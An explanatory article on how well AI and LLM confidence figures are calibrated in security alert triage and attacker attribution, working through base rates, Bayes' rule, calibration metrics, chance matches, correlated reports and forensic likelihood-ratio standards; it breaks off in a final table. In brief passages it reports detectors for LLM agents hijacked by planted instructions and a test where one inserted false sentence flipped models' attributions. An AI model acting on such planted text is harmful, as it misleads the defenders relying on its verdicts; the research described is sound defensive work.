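# Calibration of AI Systems in Threat Detection and Adversary Attribution

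## Threat alerts, attribution and what calibration means

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time. The same test applies in computer security, where analysts and software judge whether a recorded event is part of an attack (threat detection) and sometimes name the group, organisation or state behind it (attribution). Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now do much of this work, often giving a confidence figure with their judgments.

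The setting is usually a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and handles the alerts they raise. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production in their SOCs and 55% of alerts were never investigated. The survey came from Dropzone AI, which sells AI for SOCs, so the adoption figure may be somewhat too high.

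### One alert, from log entry to verdict

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) traces a single alert through an AI investigation. A mail server logs a successful login by a user called rebecca.blake from an address inside the company network. Wazuh, a program that collects logs and checks them against rules, matches the entry to its rule for successful mail logins and raises an alert with severity 3 out of 15. No AI has been involved up to this point, and the severity is a rank attached to the rule, not a probability. In other installations, a trained model detects threats, and its alerts can contain even less information. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tests its AI workflow on a hypothetical alert of this kind, whose whole text is "Suspicious behaviour".

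The next step is triage, deciding whether to investigate an alert or close it. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an LLM from 2025, handled both the triage and the investigation behind it in three separate roles. The Strategist searched the logs and found seven successful logins to the account from one address within three minutes. Its verdict was "attack", with a confidence of 0.95, reasoning that the logins came too close together for a person at a keyboard. The Adversary received the same records without the Strategist's reasoning. Its reply was that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace. The Judge then correctly closed the alert as a false alarm, with a confidence of 0.90.

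A confidence of 0.90 in "false alarm" means a 10% probability of attack. The probability therefore fell from 95% to 10% within one investigation, although nobody had retrieved any new records in between.

Commercial products work in much the same way. The agent described in Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* checks addresses and files against Google's threat intelligence (reports and data on attackers and their tools) and reconstructs which program started which. It then returns a true-positive or false-positive verdict with a confidence level, in about 60 seconds on average. Google says the agent has processed more than 5 million alerts so far, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. In designs from both Google and Microsoft, a person may never check the alerts that the agent dismisses. The example workflow in Google's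 *Agentic Automation* closes a false positive immediately if the confidence is high and sends it to an analyst if the confidence is low or medium. Microsoft's triage agent resolves whatever it classifies as a false alarm and leaves true positives open for a person to investigate.

If the login had been hostile, someone might then have asked who was behind it. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes attribution as linking operations to particular actors through their tactics, techniques and procedures, which analysts look up in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. The Strategist had already tagged the alert with one entry from that catalogue, "Valid Accounts", which refers to the use of genuine credentials. AI mostly advises at this stage. LLMs can extract group names, vulnerabilities and techniques from long threat reports. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) argue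 that AI agents could revive attribution methods that have gone largely unused because experts are scarce.

### Bayes' rule, with a thousand alerts

Alert triage means deciding whether an adversary is present, and attribution means identifying which one. A survey, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), treats them as separate tasks, and they also require separate calculations.

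Suppose that a SOC receives 1,000 mail-login alerts in a month and that 10 of them come from stolen passwords. (The numbers are invented.) The base rate, or prior, is how common attacks are among the cases judged, before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. Here it is 1%, or odds of 10 to 990, which is 1 to 99. Now suppose that a quick burst of logins shows up in 9 of the 10 attacks and in 99 of the 990 harmless cases. The burst is then nine times more probable under attack (90%) than under innocence (10%). That ratio is the likelihood ratio (LR), and Bayes' rule says how to use it:

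posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 9 gives odds of 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. A plain count gives the same answer: 9 of the 108 alerts with a burst are attacks. The probability of an attack given the evidence, called the posterior, is therefore about 8%. The burst raises the probability about eightfold, but eleven out of twelve alerts with a burst are still harmless.

The transposed conditional is the mistake of reading one of these proportions as the other. Only 10% of harmless cases show a burst (99 of 990), and someone making this mistake would conclude that a case with a burst has only a 10% chance of being harmless. The true figure is 92% (99 of 108). The Strategist's argument about rebecca.blake has a related weakness. The Strategist dwelt on how well seven quick logins fit scripted access but said little about how well they fit an ordinary mail program, which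 is the other half of the ratio. The "Valid Accounts" label is even weaker evidence. As the Adversary noted in reply, the label applies to every successful login, so among login alerts its LR is 1 and it should not change anyone's estimate.

The test sample that Tsegai and colleagues used held 433 alerts like this one from the mail-login rule, and all of them were harmless. This is limited evidence about stolen passwords in general, because the simulated campaign consisted almost entirely of scans against a web server. In that environment, though, assigning 0.95 to "attack" required far stronger evidence than a cluster of logins.

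Statisticians often take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, write the rule as log posterior odds = log LR + log prior odds, and call log LR the weight of evidence. This form is useful because it separates the LR, which depends on the evidence, from the prior, which depends on where and when the evidence turned up. A second piece of evidence adds a second weight, but it counts at full value only if it is independent of the first under each hypothesis.

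Attribution needs its own prior and likelihood ratios because it compares one group with the other groups that might have carried out the attack, whereas detection compares an attack with innocent activity. The same evidence can be strong for one question and worthless for the other. For example, a hacking tool that every group uses may prove an intrusion without helping to identify the attacker. *Synthetic APTs* raises the prospect that more evidence will be like this, because different attackers who work through the same AI agents leave similar traces in the early phases of an operation.

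The probability that a particular group is behind an alert is the probability that there was an attack multiplied by the probability that the group was responsible if there was one. The burst of logins has a 1-in-12 chance of being an attack. If an analyst thinks a certain group is 60% likely to be responsible *if* there was an attack, the probability that this group is behind the alert is 5%. Saying only that the group is "60% likely" assumes that there was an attack.

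### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is a property of many verdicts taken together, so one wrong verdict at 0.95 does not show that a system is miscalibrated. A calibrated system is wrong on one in twenty of the verdicts it gives at that level. Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is the ability to rank true cases above false ones, whatever numbers are attached to them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

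The table gives the same idea for ten alerts, two of which are attacks. Each detector outputs a probability of attack.

| Alerts | Truth | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | attack | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3–4 | harmless | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5–10 | harmless | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Detector A scores all ten alerts at 0.2. It is calibrated, because two of them are attacks, but it does not distinguish one alert from another. Detector B ranks both attacks above everything else, but its scores are badly wrong, since none of the eight alerts it scored at 0.8 was an attack. Detector C is both calibrated and useful. It clears six alerts and leaves four, two of which are attacks. Relabelling B's scores would easily repair it, but relabelling could not help A, because A gives every alert the same score.

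Two measures recur in the research. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the cases into groups with similar stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that turned out true, and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |share true − average confidence|

For detectors A and C the ECE is 0. For B it is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.66. The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared distance between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless event. A scores 0.16, B 0.51 and C 0.10, and lower is better. The Brier score thus separates A from C where ECE does not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the general point that a system can push its ECE towards zero by always stating the overall average. They add that ECE also shifts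 with the choice of groups. For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for A, which is no better than a coin toss, 1 for B and 0.875 for C. (Forensic scientists score likelihood ratios directly, with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr.)

A detector's calibration and ECE both depend on the mix of cases. Suppose a detector's makers test it on a collection in which half the cases are attacks, and nine in ten of the cases it scores at 0.9 are attacks. Prior odds of 1 to 1 have become posterior odds of 9 to 1, so a score of 0.9 reflects an LR of 9. They then install it where one case in ten thousand is an attack. If attacks and harmless events each look as they did in testing, the LR is still 9, but the posterior odds are 9 to 9,999, or about one attack in 1,100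 such cases. The detector still scores these cases at 0.9, so it is no longer calibrated, although it ranks cases as well as before.

This concern applies to published results. In Tsegai and colleagues' main sample, 18% of the alerts came from attacks, and in their second scenario about 6% did. They note that in working SOCs only a negligible fraction of alerts correspond to confirmed compromises.

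Confidence figures are hard to trust for three reasons. First, when attacks are rare, most flagged cases can be harmless even if the evidence looks strong. Second, innocent activity sometimes happens to leave the same trace as an attack. For 3 of the 225 attack alerts in the main sample, the logs held a harmless line that was identical except for its timestamp and process number. Third, pieces of evidence can be correlated, meaning that they share a source or a cause of error. For example, all three AI roles in the second scenario agreed to dismiss a real attack after the only search had returned nothing beyond the original alert.

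### Where a confidence figure comes from

A figure such as 0.95 can have at least three origins, and the number alone does not reveal which.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort cases into classes. It computes its score from the input by a fixed formula. The type that Noé and colleagues discuss calculates a log-likelihood ratio, adds the log prior odds and converts the sum into a probability. They note that the prior is usually the proportion of each class in the training data. The score therefore depends on the training set's base rate, which is how the problem with the half-and-half collection arises in practice.

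An LLM can also state its confidence as a figure. This self-report, or verbalised confidence, is generated as text in the same way as the rest of the answer. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, measured it on models that are now old. GPT-4o was right 90% of the time on easy factual questions, with an ECE of about 0.07, but only 35% of the time on a hard set, with an ECE of 0.45. Its stated confidence did not fall nearly as far as its accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that careful prompting does not consistently remove such overconfidence.

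The third origin is agreement across repeated samples. The operator runs the model several times on the same input, with some randomness, and counts how often it gives the same answer. Google and Microsoft do not describe their agents' figures as produced this way, but the method is common in research.

 

*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) compared agreement and self-report as confidence measures for extracting threat actors, vulnerabilities and attack techniques from reports on real intrusions. Two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, each processed the text five more times, and an item's agreement score was the share of runs that reproduced it. For vulnerabilities, ECE was 0.84 to 0.94 for self-report and 0.16 to 0.21 for agreement. Part of the error arises because the answer key lists only the main items of each campaign and counts other relevant ones as wrong.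 Better calibration did not always bring better ranking. When GLM-5.3-Flash extracted threat-actor names, keeping the 30% of items with the highest self-reported confidence raised precision (the share of extracted names that were correct) by 32 percentage points, compared with 23 for the top 30% by agreement.

Agreement between runs measures how stable an answer is, and a mistake with a stable cause will recur on every run. Qian inserted one false attribution sentence into the reports for 45 test cases, and it flipped the models' high-confidence judgements in at least 95.6% of them.

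An LLM also assigns a probability to each word or word fragment (token) of its answer, which resembles a classifier's score. Whether this signal is better calibrated than self-report seems to depend heavily on how it is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers and self-reports of five open models fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured the token probabilities. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which signal had the lower ECE.

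Buyers can seldom look up how well calibrated these systems are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

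## Calculating the effect of rare attacks, chance matches and shared sources

Bayes' rule needs only a prior and a likelihood ratio, so anyone can work out much about threat detection before collecting any security data, as the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson did in 1999. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams edit their detection rules, treats the later research on coping with alerts as a response to Axelsson's result.

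### Rare attacks

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who also has other duties. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson guessed that attackers attempt two intrusions a day, and used an earlier study of intrusions into Sun computers to assume that each leaves traces in ten records. So 20 of the million daily records belong to intrusions, a prior probability of 2 in 100,000.

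Now give the site a detector with perfect recall, meaning that it flags every intrusion, and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Axelsson grouped the records into events of ten records each, which makes 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The detector raises 2 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so its precision is 2/102, or about 2%. If the false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000 instead, there is only about one false alarm a day. Two out of three alarms are then real, or 67%. (The 1999 paper misprints this figure as "0.66%".) In general:

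precision = (prior × recall) ÷ [prior × recall + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate]

Recall makes much less difference. At the lower false-positive rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from 67% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit a detector's performance. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the required false-positive rate with published test results. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to the rate the hypothetical site would need.

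The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the person who reads them. An officer can investigate only so many alarms, and will stop looking if nearly all of them turn out to be false. Axelsson thought officers would lose trust in the alarms before they ran out of time to check them. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so the argument rested on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

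Rearranging the formula gives the highest false-positive rate that still delivers a chosen precision:

highest tolerable rate = prior odds × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The detector at Axelsson's site can flag at most 2 in 100,000 harmless events if half its alarms are to be real, and at most 1 in 450,000 if nine in ten are to be real.

AI triage makes limited human attention less of a constraint. An agent that takes a minute per alert could read all 102 alarms in under two hours without a lapse in attention. However, it still has to start from the right prior probability that an alarm is a real attack, which in this queue is 2%. Closing every alarm unread would be correct 98% of the time, so high accuracy on "harmless" verdicts doesn't show that an agent can recognise an attack.

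### What counts as one case

The prior depends on the unit being classified, and 2 in 100,000 is the prior for events in a log. Suppose the officer instead asks which user accounts an intruder has taken over today. If two of 24 accounts are victims, the prior is 1 in 12, and attacks no longer look rare. But each account produces over 4,000 events a day. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, spread evenly and at random, nearly every harmless account will raise at least one. The officer will flag almost all 24 accounts, and only about 8% of those will be victims. With one false alarm per 100,000 events, about 4% of the harmless accounts will raise one, and precision will be 69%, close to the original 67%. Choosing a larger unit raises the prior, but it also raises the false-positive rate because each unit contains more events that could trigger a false alarm.

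Filtering is more effective. The prior is about a thousand times higher in the queue of 102 alarms than in the raw events. Suppose a triage agent passes on 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones. It would raise 5,000 false alarms a day if applied to the raw events. When it filters the queue instead, it passes on an average of 1.8 real alarms and 5 false ones a day, so about 26% of the alarms that reach the officer are real.

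The 5% is the weak point of this calculation, because every harmless event in the queue has already set off one detector and so probably looks more like an attack than ordinary activity does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured this effect in detectors that look for AI agents an attacker has taken over by planting instructions in the material the agents read. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. Changing the share of harmless sessions that closely resembled attacks moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

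A precision of 7.6% at that base rate implies a likelihood ratio of about 4, which would give a precision of about 80% on an evenly split test set. Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed attacks with harmless cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. None of the evaluations varied that share.

Real base rates are hard to obtain because SOCs seldom share their data. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained them from the nine-person SOC of a US supercomputing centre. Its network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, and the base rate depends heavily on how the alerts are counted.

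| What is counted | Positive cases | All cases | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts linked to successful attacks | 1,114 | 14.4 million | 1 in 13,000 |
| The same, leaving out one hacked database server | 13 | 14.4 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Alerts linked to failed attacks | 3.9 million | 14.4 million | 27% |
| Days with a successful attack | 3 | about 600 | 1 in 200 |

The intruder on the database server used it to scan other machines and guess passwords, which set off 1,101 alerts in a day. That day, 6% of all alerts were related to a real compromise. When someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, 1 alert in 24,921 was related to a real compromise.

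The gap between failed and successful attacks is a particular problem for AI verdicts. If an agent gives an alert a 27% probability of being "an attack", that figure could be well calibrated as the probability that someone tried to break in, but thousands of times too high as the probability that someone succeeded. Axelsson's two intrusions a day were attempts. A further 49% of the supercomputing centre's alerts correctly matched a rule but had an acceptable explanation, such as a scheduled security test.

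Defenders can also raise the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against impersonation, suggests checking only the interactions that lead to important decisions. Security teams often permanently narrow a detection rule so that it no longer fires on known harmless activity, as *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes. The alerts that remain are more likely to be real, but an attacker whose actions fall within the exclusion will not set off the rule.

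### Chance matches

Attribution often begins with a search. An analyst, or an AI agent, compares an incident with a catalogue of known groups and looks for a resemblance in tools or methods. If there are N groups and each has a probability p of resembling the incident by accident, then:

expected number of chance matches = N × p

probability of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If there are 150 groups and the accidental resemblance rate is 2%, the search will turn up three chance matches on average. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) It will turn up at least one about 95% of the time, even if none of the groups had anything to do with the incident.

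If the analyst had a reason to name one group beforehand and compared the incident with that group alone, the chance of an accidental match is only 2%. An analyst who runs the full search, finds a match and reports "only a 2% chance of coincidence" understates the chance of an accidental match, because the 2% applies to a single comparison chosen beforehand.

Suppose that a group's own attacks show the resemblance 80% of the time. A match then has an LR of 80% ÷ 2%, or 40, however the analyst found it, but the resulting probability also depends on the prior. If earlier evidence had made the named group as likely as not, the match raises its probability to 98%. If the analyst had no suspect, and each of the 150 groups was equally likely, the prior odds for any one of them were 1 to 149, and the match raises the matching group's probability to only 21%.

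The probability also depends on how many other groups match. If exactly one group matches, its probability rises to 57%, because the other 149 didn't match and are therefore less likely to be the culprit. If three groups match, each has a probability of 27%. All these figures depend on the culprit being in the catalogue. If there was a 50% chance before the search that the culprit was an uncatalogued group, the probability for a single match falls from 57% to 18%.

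Statisticians have argued for decades about the same problem in searches of DNA databases. Pollanen (2025) sets out the two positions in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. Stockmarr argued that searching a database weakens a match, since a larger search is more likely to produce a coincidence. Balding replied that the likelihood ratio is the same however the match was found. Pollanen argues that the expected number of chance matches decides which concern matters in practice. A full DNA profile might match a random person with a probability of one in a trillion, so a search of a million people would produce about 0.000001 chance matches on average, and the likelihood ratio outweighs the low prior. The search of 150 groups would produce three chance matches on average, so the prior matters a great deal.

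Flexible matching rules make coincidences far more common. Pollanen imagines a system that records 1,000 attributes of each person, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on any one of them. The probability of matching on 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. The probability of matching on *any* 15 or more is 0.0226%, or about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. With 2,000 attributes and the same threshold of 15, the formula gives more than 80,000 false alerts. Pollanen had no operational data to test the model on, but the same arithmetic applies when analysts compare an incident with lists of techniques, so sharing at least 15 techniques is weaker evidence when the lists are longer.

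Both examples treat matches as independent, but hacking groups often share tools. This doesn't change the expected number of chance matches, N × p, but it does change the probability of at least one. If the 150 groups consisted of 30 families of five, and the members of a family always matched together, the search would still average three chance matches. The probability of at least one would fall from 95% to 45%, and any match would come with four others. An analyst might mistake those five matches for five separate pieces of evidence.

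### Shared sources

To see why likelihood ratios multiply only for independent evidence, call two pieces of evidence E1 and E2. The probability of seeing both is the probability of E1 times the probability of E2 *given* E1, so:

LR of both = LR of E1 × [P(E2 given E1 and attack) ÷ P(E2 given E1 and no attack)]

The part in brackets equals the ordinary LR of E2 only if E1 and E2 are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that seeing E1 doesn't change the probability of E2 among attacks or among harmless cases.

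The burst of quick logins in the earlier mail-server example had an LR of 9. Suppose a second rule looks for logins too fast for a human, and it also has an LR of 9. Multiplying gives 81, which would raise a 1% prior to 45%. But both rules read the same log lines. If the second fires whenever the first does, the part in brackets is 1, the combined LR is still 9 and the posterior is still 8%. (Multiplying probabilities without establishing independence also misled the courts in the trials of Malcolm Collins in California and Sally Clark in England.)

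Threat intelligence is especially vulnerable to counting the same evidence twice because organisations pass on one another's reports. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, give an example in which two reports each support a conclusion with 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%. This calculation is valid only if the reports are independent and the prior odds are even. If the prior odds are not even, it counts the base rate twice. Kantor and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" in which the same information keeps coming back, and note that it is rarely clear from a report which other reports it drew on. One state security expert they consulted gave automatically generated indicators a "high" confidence rating if multiple sources had detected them.

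For numerical estimates, there is a simple formula for how much repetition is worth. Suppose k estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Averaging k independent estimates divides the variance of the error by k. With correlation, the variance of the average is [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k times that of a single estimate. The k estimates are therefore worth

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

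independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, six estimates are worth 1.7 and 32 are worth 1.9, and no number of them can be worth more than 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources with normally distributed errors are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives this formula for reports drawn from one source and says that it is exact only for normal, equally correlated errors. In Bara's simulation with ρ = 0.5, treating 32 reports as independent produced "95%" ranges that contained the true value only 38% of the time. The same ceiling applies to repeated runs of one language model that share an error.

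The formula is only an approximation here because a verdict of "malicious" or "harmless" is a yes-or-no report. Suppose six threat reports agree that an internet address belongs to an attacker, and each report is right 65% of the time, whichever answer is true. Each report then has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 65 ÷ 35, or 1.86. If all six are independent, their combined LR is 1.86 to the sixth power, or about 41.

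Now suppose the six reports come from two independent sources, three from each. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact values for this arrangement as a benchmark for an experiment on language models. In its model, a source is right or wrong about whether the address is malicious, and each report either repeats the source correctly or reverses it. Dependence is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source. A dependence of 0.6 corresponds to a source that is right about 69% of the time and reports that each reverse it about 10% of the time. The three reports from a source are then all "malicious" with a probability of 0.50 if the address is malicious and 0.23 if it is not, for an LR of 2.2. This is as much evidence as 1.274 independent reports would provide. Two such sources have a combined LR of 2.2 × 2.2, or about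 4.8.

| Dependence within each source | Exact weight of three agreeing reports | Weight by the formula for normal errors | Combined LR of all six (exact) | Posterior from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 41 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.875 | 8.2 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.364 | 4.8 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 | 3% |

Even modest dependence removes most of the apparent strength of the six reports. With a dependence of 0.3, the posterior is 8%, much closer to the 3% for exact copies than to the 29% for independent reports. Between those two extremes, the formula for normal errors gives the reports slightly too much weight, but ignoring dependence causes a much larger error.

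Counting each source once is a common remedy, but it is exactly right only in the bottom row. In the top row, where the reports share a source label but err independently, it discards two thirds of the evidence. An analyst therefore has to know how the reports came about, which may not be clear from the reports themselves. Bara proves this with two reports that agree, each 70% reliable, and a prior of 50%. The correct posterior is 70% if one report is a copy of the other and 84.5% if they are independent. The reports look identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only their content must be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

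A record of each report's sources would help show whether the reports are independent, but it would not be conclusive. Two vendors may list different sources that both rely on the same inaccurate database.

### Unknown and changing inputs

All of these results depend on inputs that few organisations know. Axelsson called the probabilities in the original argument subjective. Even the supercomputing centre's figures are incomplete. Yang and colleagues could not explain 24% of the alerts, and the network monitor had raised no relevant alert for 4 of the 11 successful attacks over a longer period, so some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Dependence between reports is even harder to measure, because that requires many cases in which someone later established whether each report was true and where it came from.

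Attackers can also change the inputs. A flood of scans changes the mix of alerts in the queue, and an intruder who copies the habits of an ordinary mail program lowers the LR of the evidence. A group that switches to widely used tools makes chance matches more common. An attacker can make several threat reports depend on the same source by planting a false claim where they will all pick it up. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars to break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

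A known change in the base rate is fairly easy to correct by adjusting a detector's scores to the new prior. When the rate is uncertain, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting precision over a plausible range. For example, the 8% posterior for a burst of logins falls to 0.9% if the prior is 0.1% instead of 1%, and rises to 50% if the prior is 10%. Analysts can also report a range when they don't know how dependent their sources are. An analyst with a 1% prior and six agreeing reports of unknown origin could give the full range in the table, from 3% to 29%.

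## Forensic standards for stating the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists often have to report on evidence without knowing the prior. A laboratory that compares fibres from a crime scene with a suspect's jacket can estimate how strongly a match counts against the suspect, but it doesn't know what the witnesses saw or who else had a motive. Most specialists in forensic statistics therefore want experts to report a likelihood ratio (LR) and leave the prior to the judge or jury. Several organisations have written this approach into standards, which could also guide security analysts who name the group behind an attack.

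### What a likelihood ratio requires

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) set out the method in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015). An expert starts with at least two propositions that cannot both be true, usually one from each side of the case. For a bloodstain at a burglary, the propositions might be "the blood came from the defendant" and "the blood came from some unknown person". The expert then estimates the likelihood ratio (LR) of the findings for one proposition against the other. Without an alternative proposition, the expert cannot assess the strength of the findings and must say so in the report.

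The propositions also have to match the question in dispute. ENFSI gives the example of a suspect who has a victim's DNA on his hands but says it got there through innocent contact. The LR for "the DNA is the victim's" may be very large, but nobody disputes whose DNA it is, and a court could easily mistake that LR for strong evidence of an assault. Similarly, in computer security, strong evidence that a program comes from one group's toolkit is weaker evidence that the group ran it on a particular network, because someone else may have copied it.

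The probability of the evidence under the alternative proposition depends on the relevant population, meaning the people or objects that could have produced the trace if the first proposition is false. A shoe-sole pattern that is rare in the country as a whole may be common among members of a running club.

For questions about what someone did, ENFSI asks experts to write down the possible findings and their probabilities before examining anything, so that the results do not shape their expectations. Experts must also count the features that do not match. An analyst works in the opposite order when they search a catalogue for the group that best matches an intrusion and only then estimate how distinctive the match is.

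### Current standards and a verbal scale

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21043-4, the fourth part of its *Forensic sciences* (2025), in June 2025. This standard on interpretation applies to every forensic discipline. It requires experts to address alternative propositions whether their opinion comes directly from human judgement or through a statistical model, so it seems to cover AI tools used in legal proceedings. In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) explain how laboratories can meet the standard with likelihood ratios that they have calibrated and validated under real casework conditions.

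In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) gives more specific guidance, including how precise a likelihood ratio should be. An expert with a large, relevant and reliable data set reports the number to two significant figures, or one if it is below 10. If the data are structured but limited, the expert gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". An expert relying only on experience chooses a phrase from a verbal scale and warns that other experts may well disagree.

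The table shows the Regulator's scale. The last two columns are not part of it. They apply Bayes' rule to two different priors.

| LR | The observations are ... if A rather than B were true | Posterior from a prior of 1 in 100 | Posterior from a prior of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | no more probable | 1–3% | 0.01–0.03% |
| 3–10 | slightly more probable | 3–9% | 0.03–0.1% |
| 10–100 | more probable | 9–50% | 0.1–1% |
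| 100–1,000 | much more probable | 50–91% | 1–9% |
| 1,000–10,000 | very much more probable | 91–99% | 9–50% |

The earlier burst of mail logins, with an LR of 9, would be "slightly more probable" if there were an attack. Even evidence at the top of the scale can leave a proposition more likely false than true if the prior is low enough. The Regulator doubts that a single observation would reach an LR above 1,000 without a high-quality data set, and warns experts against double-counting findings that depend on each other.

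Such scales assign words to LRs by convention. "Much more probable" means an LR of 100 to 1,000 on the Regulator's scale but 1,000 to 10,000 on ENFSI's illustrative scale. The Regulator therefore tells experts to show the full scale in their reports and tells readers not to convert a phrase back into a number.

### Validation

An expert's estimates may be wrong even if the reasoning is sound. In one experiment, handwriting examiners estimated how common various handwriting features were and were off by an average of 20 percentage points. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, cite this result among the criticisms of subjective likelihood ratios. The remedy is to test the expert or the system on many cases with known answers.

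In *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones*, McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2025) calculated likelihood ratios (LRs) from records that phones keep of their owners' movements. Volunteers carried four iPhone models at once while they performed 19 activities, including running, riding a tram and hitting a punching bag. For each minute of data, a machine-learning model produced a score for one activity against another, and a second model converted the score into a probability. The researchers then expressed the probability as odds and divided the odds by the ratio of the two activities in the training data. This removes the training set's base rate, which an ordinary classifier leaves in its score. They tested the system on people whose data had not been used in training, and capped very large and very small LRs because too few cases supported such extreme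 values.

A Tippett plot shows the results of such a test. For each LR, one curve gives the share of true matches that scored at least that high, and a second curve gives the share of false matches that did. The plot might show, for instance, that 5% of false matches received an LR of at least 10.

The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) sums up performance in one number:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over true matches + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over false ones]

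The penalty for an LR of 1 is one bit whichever proposition is true, so a system that always outputs 1 has a Cllr of 1. The penalty for an LR of 100 is 0.014 bits if it supports the true proposition and log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits, if it supports the false one. An LR of a million that supports the false proposition has a penalty of about 20 bits.

Suppose a system always reports an LR of either 100 or 1/100 and points the right way in 85% of cases of each kind. Its Cllr is 0.85 × 0.014 + 0.15 × 6.7, or about 1.01, which is slightly worse than providing no evidence. The system's answers are still informative, but its LRs overstate the strength of the evidence. At this accuracy it should report LRs of 85 ÷ 15, or 5.7, and 1/5.7, which would lower its Cllr to 0.61.

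Analysts use the same idea to split Cllr into two parts. They replace the scores with the values that give the lowest possible Cllr without changing the scores' order. This lowest Cllr is the discrimination loss, and the difference between it and the original Cllr is the calibration loss. In the example, these are 0.61 and 0.40.

The split distinguishes the three detectors in the opening section's first table, each of which scored ten alerts, two of them attacks. Converting a score to odds and dividing by the prior odds of 2 to 8 gives its LR. For example, Detector B's scores of 0.9 for attacks and 0.8 for harmless alerts become LRs of 36 and 16.

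| Detector | ECE | Cllr | Discrimination loss | Calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.2 for every alert) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
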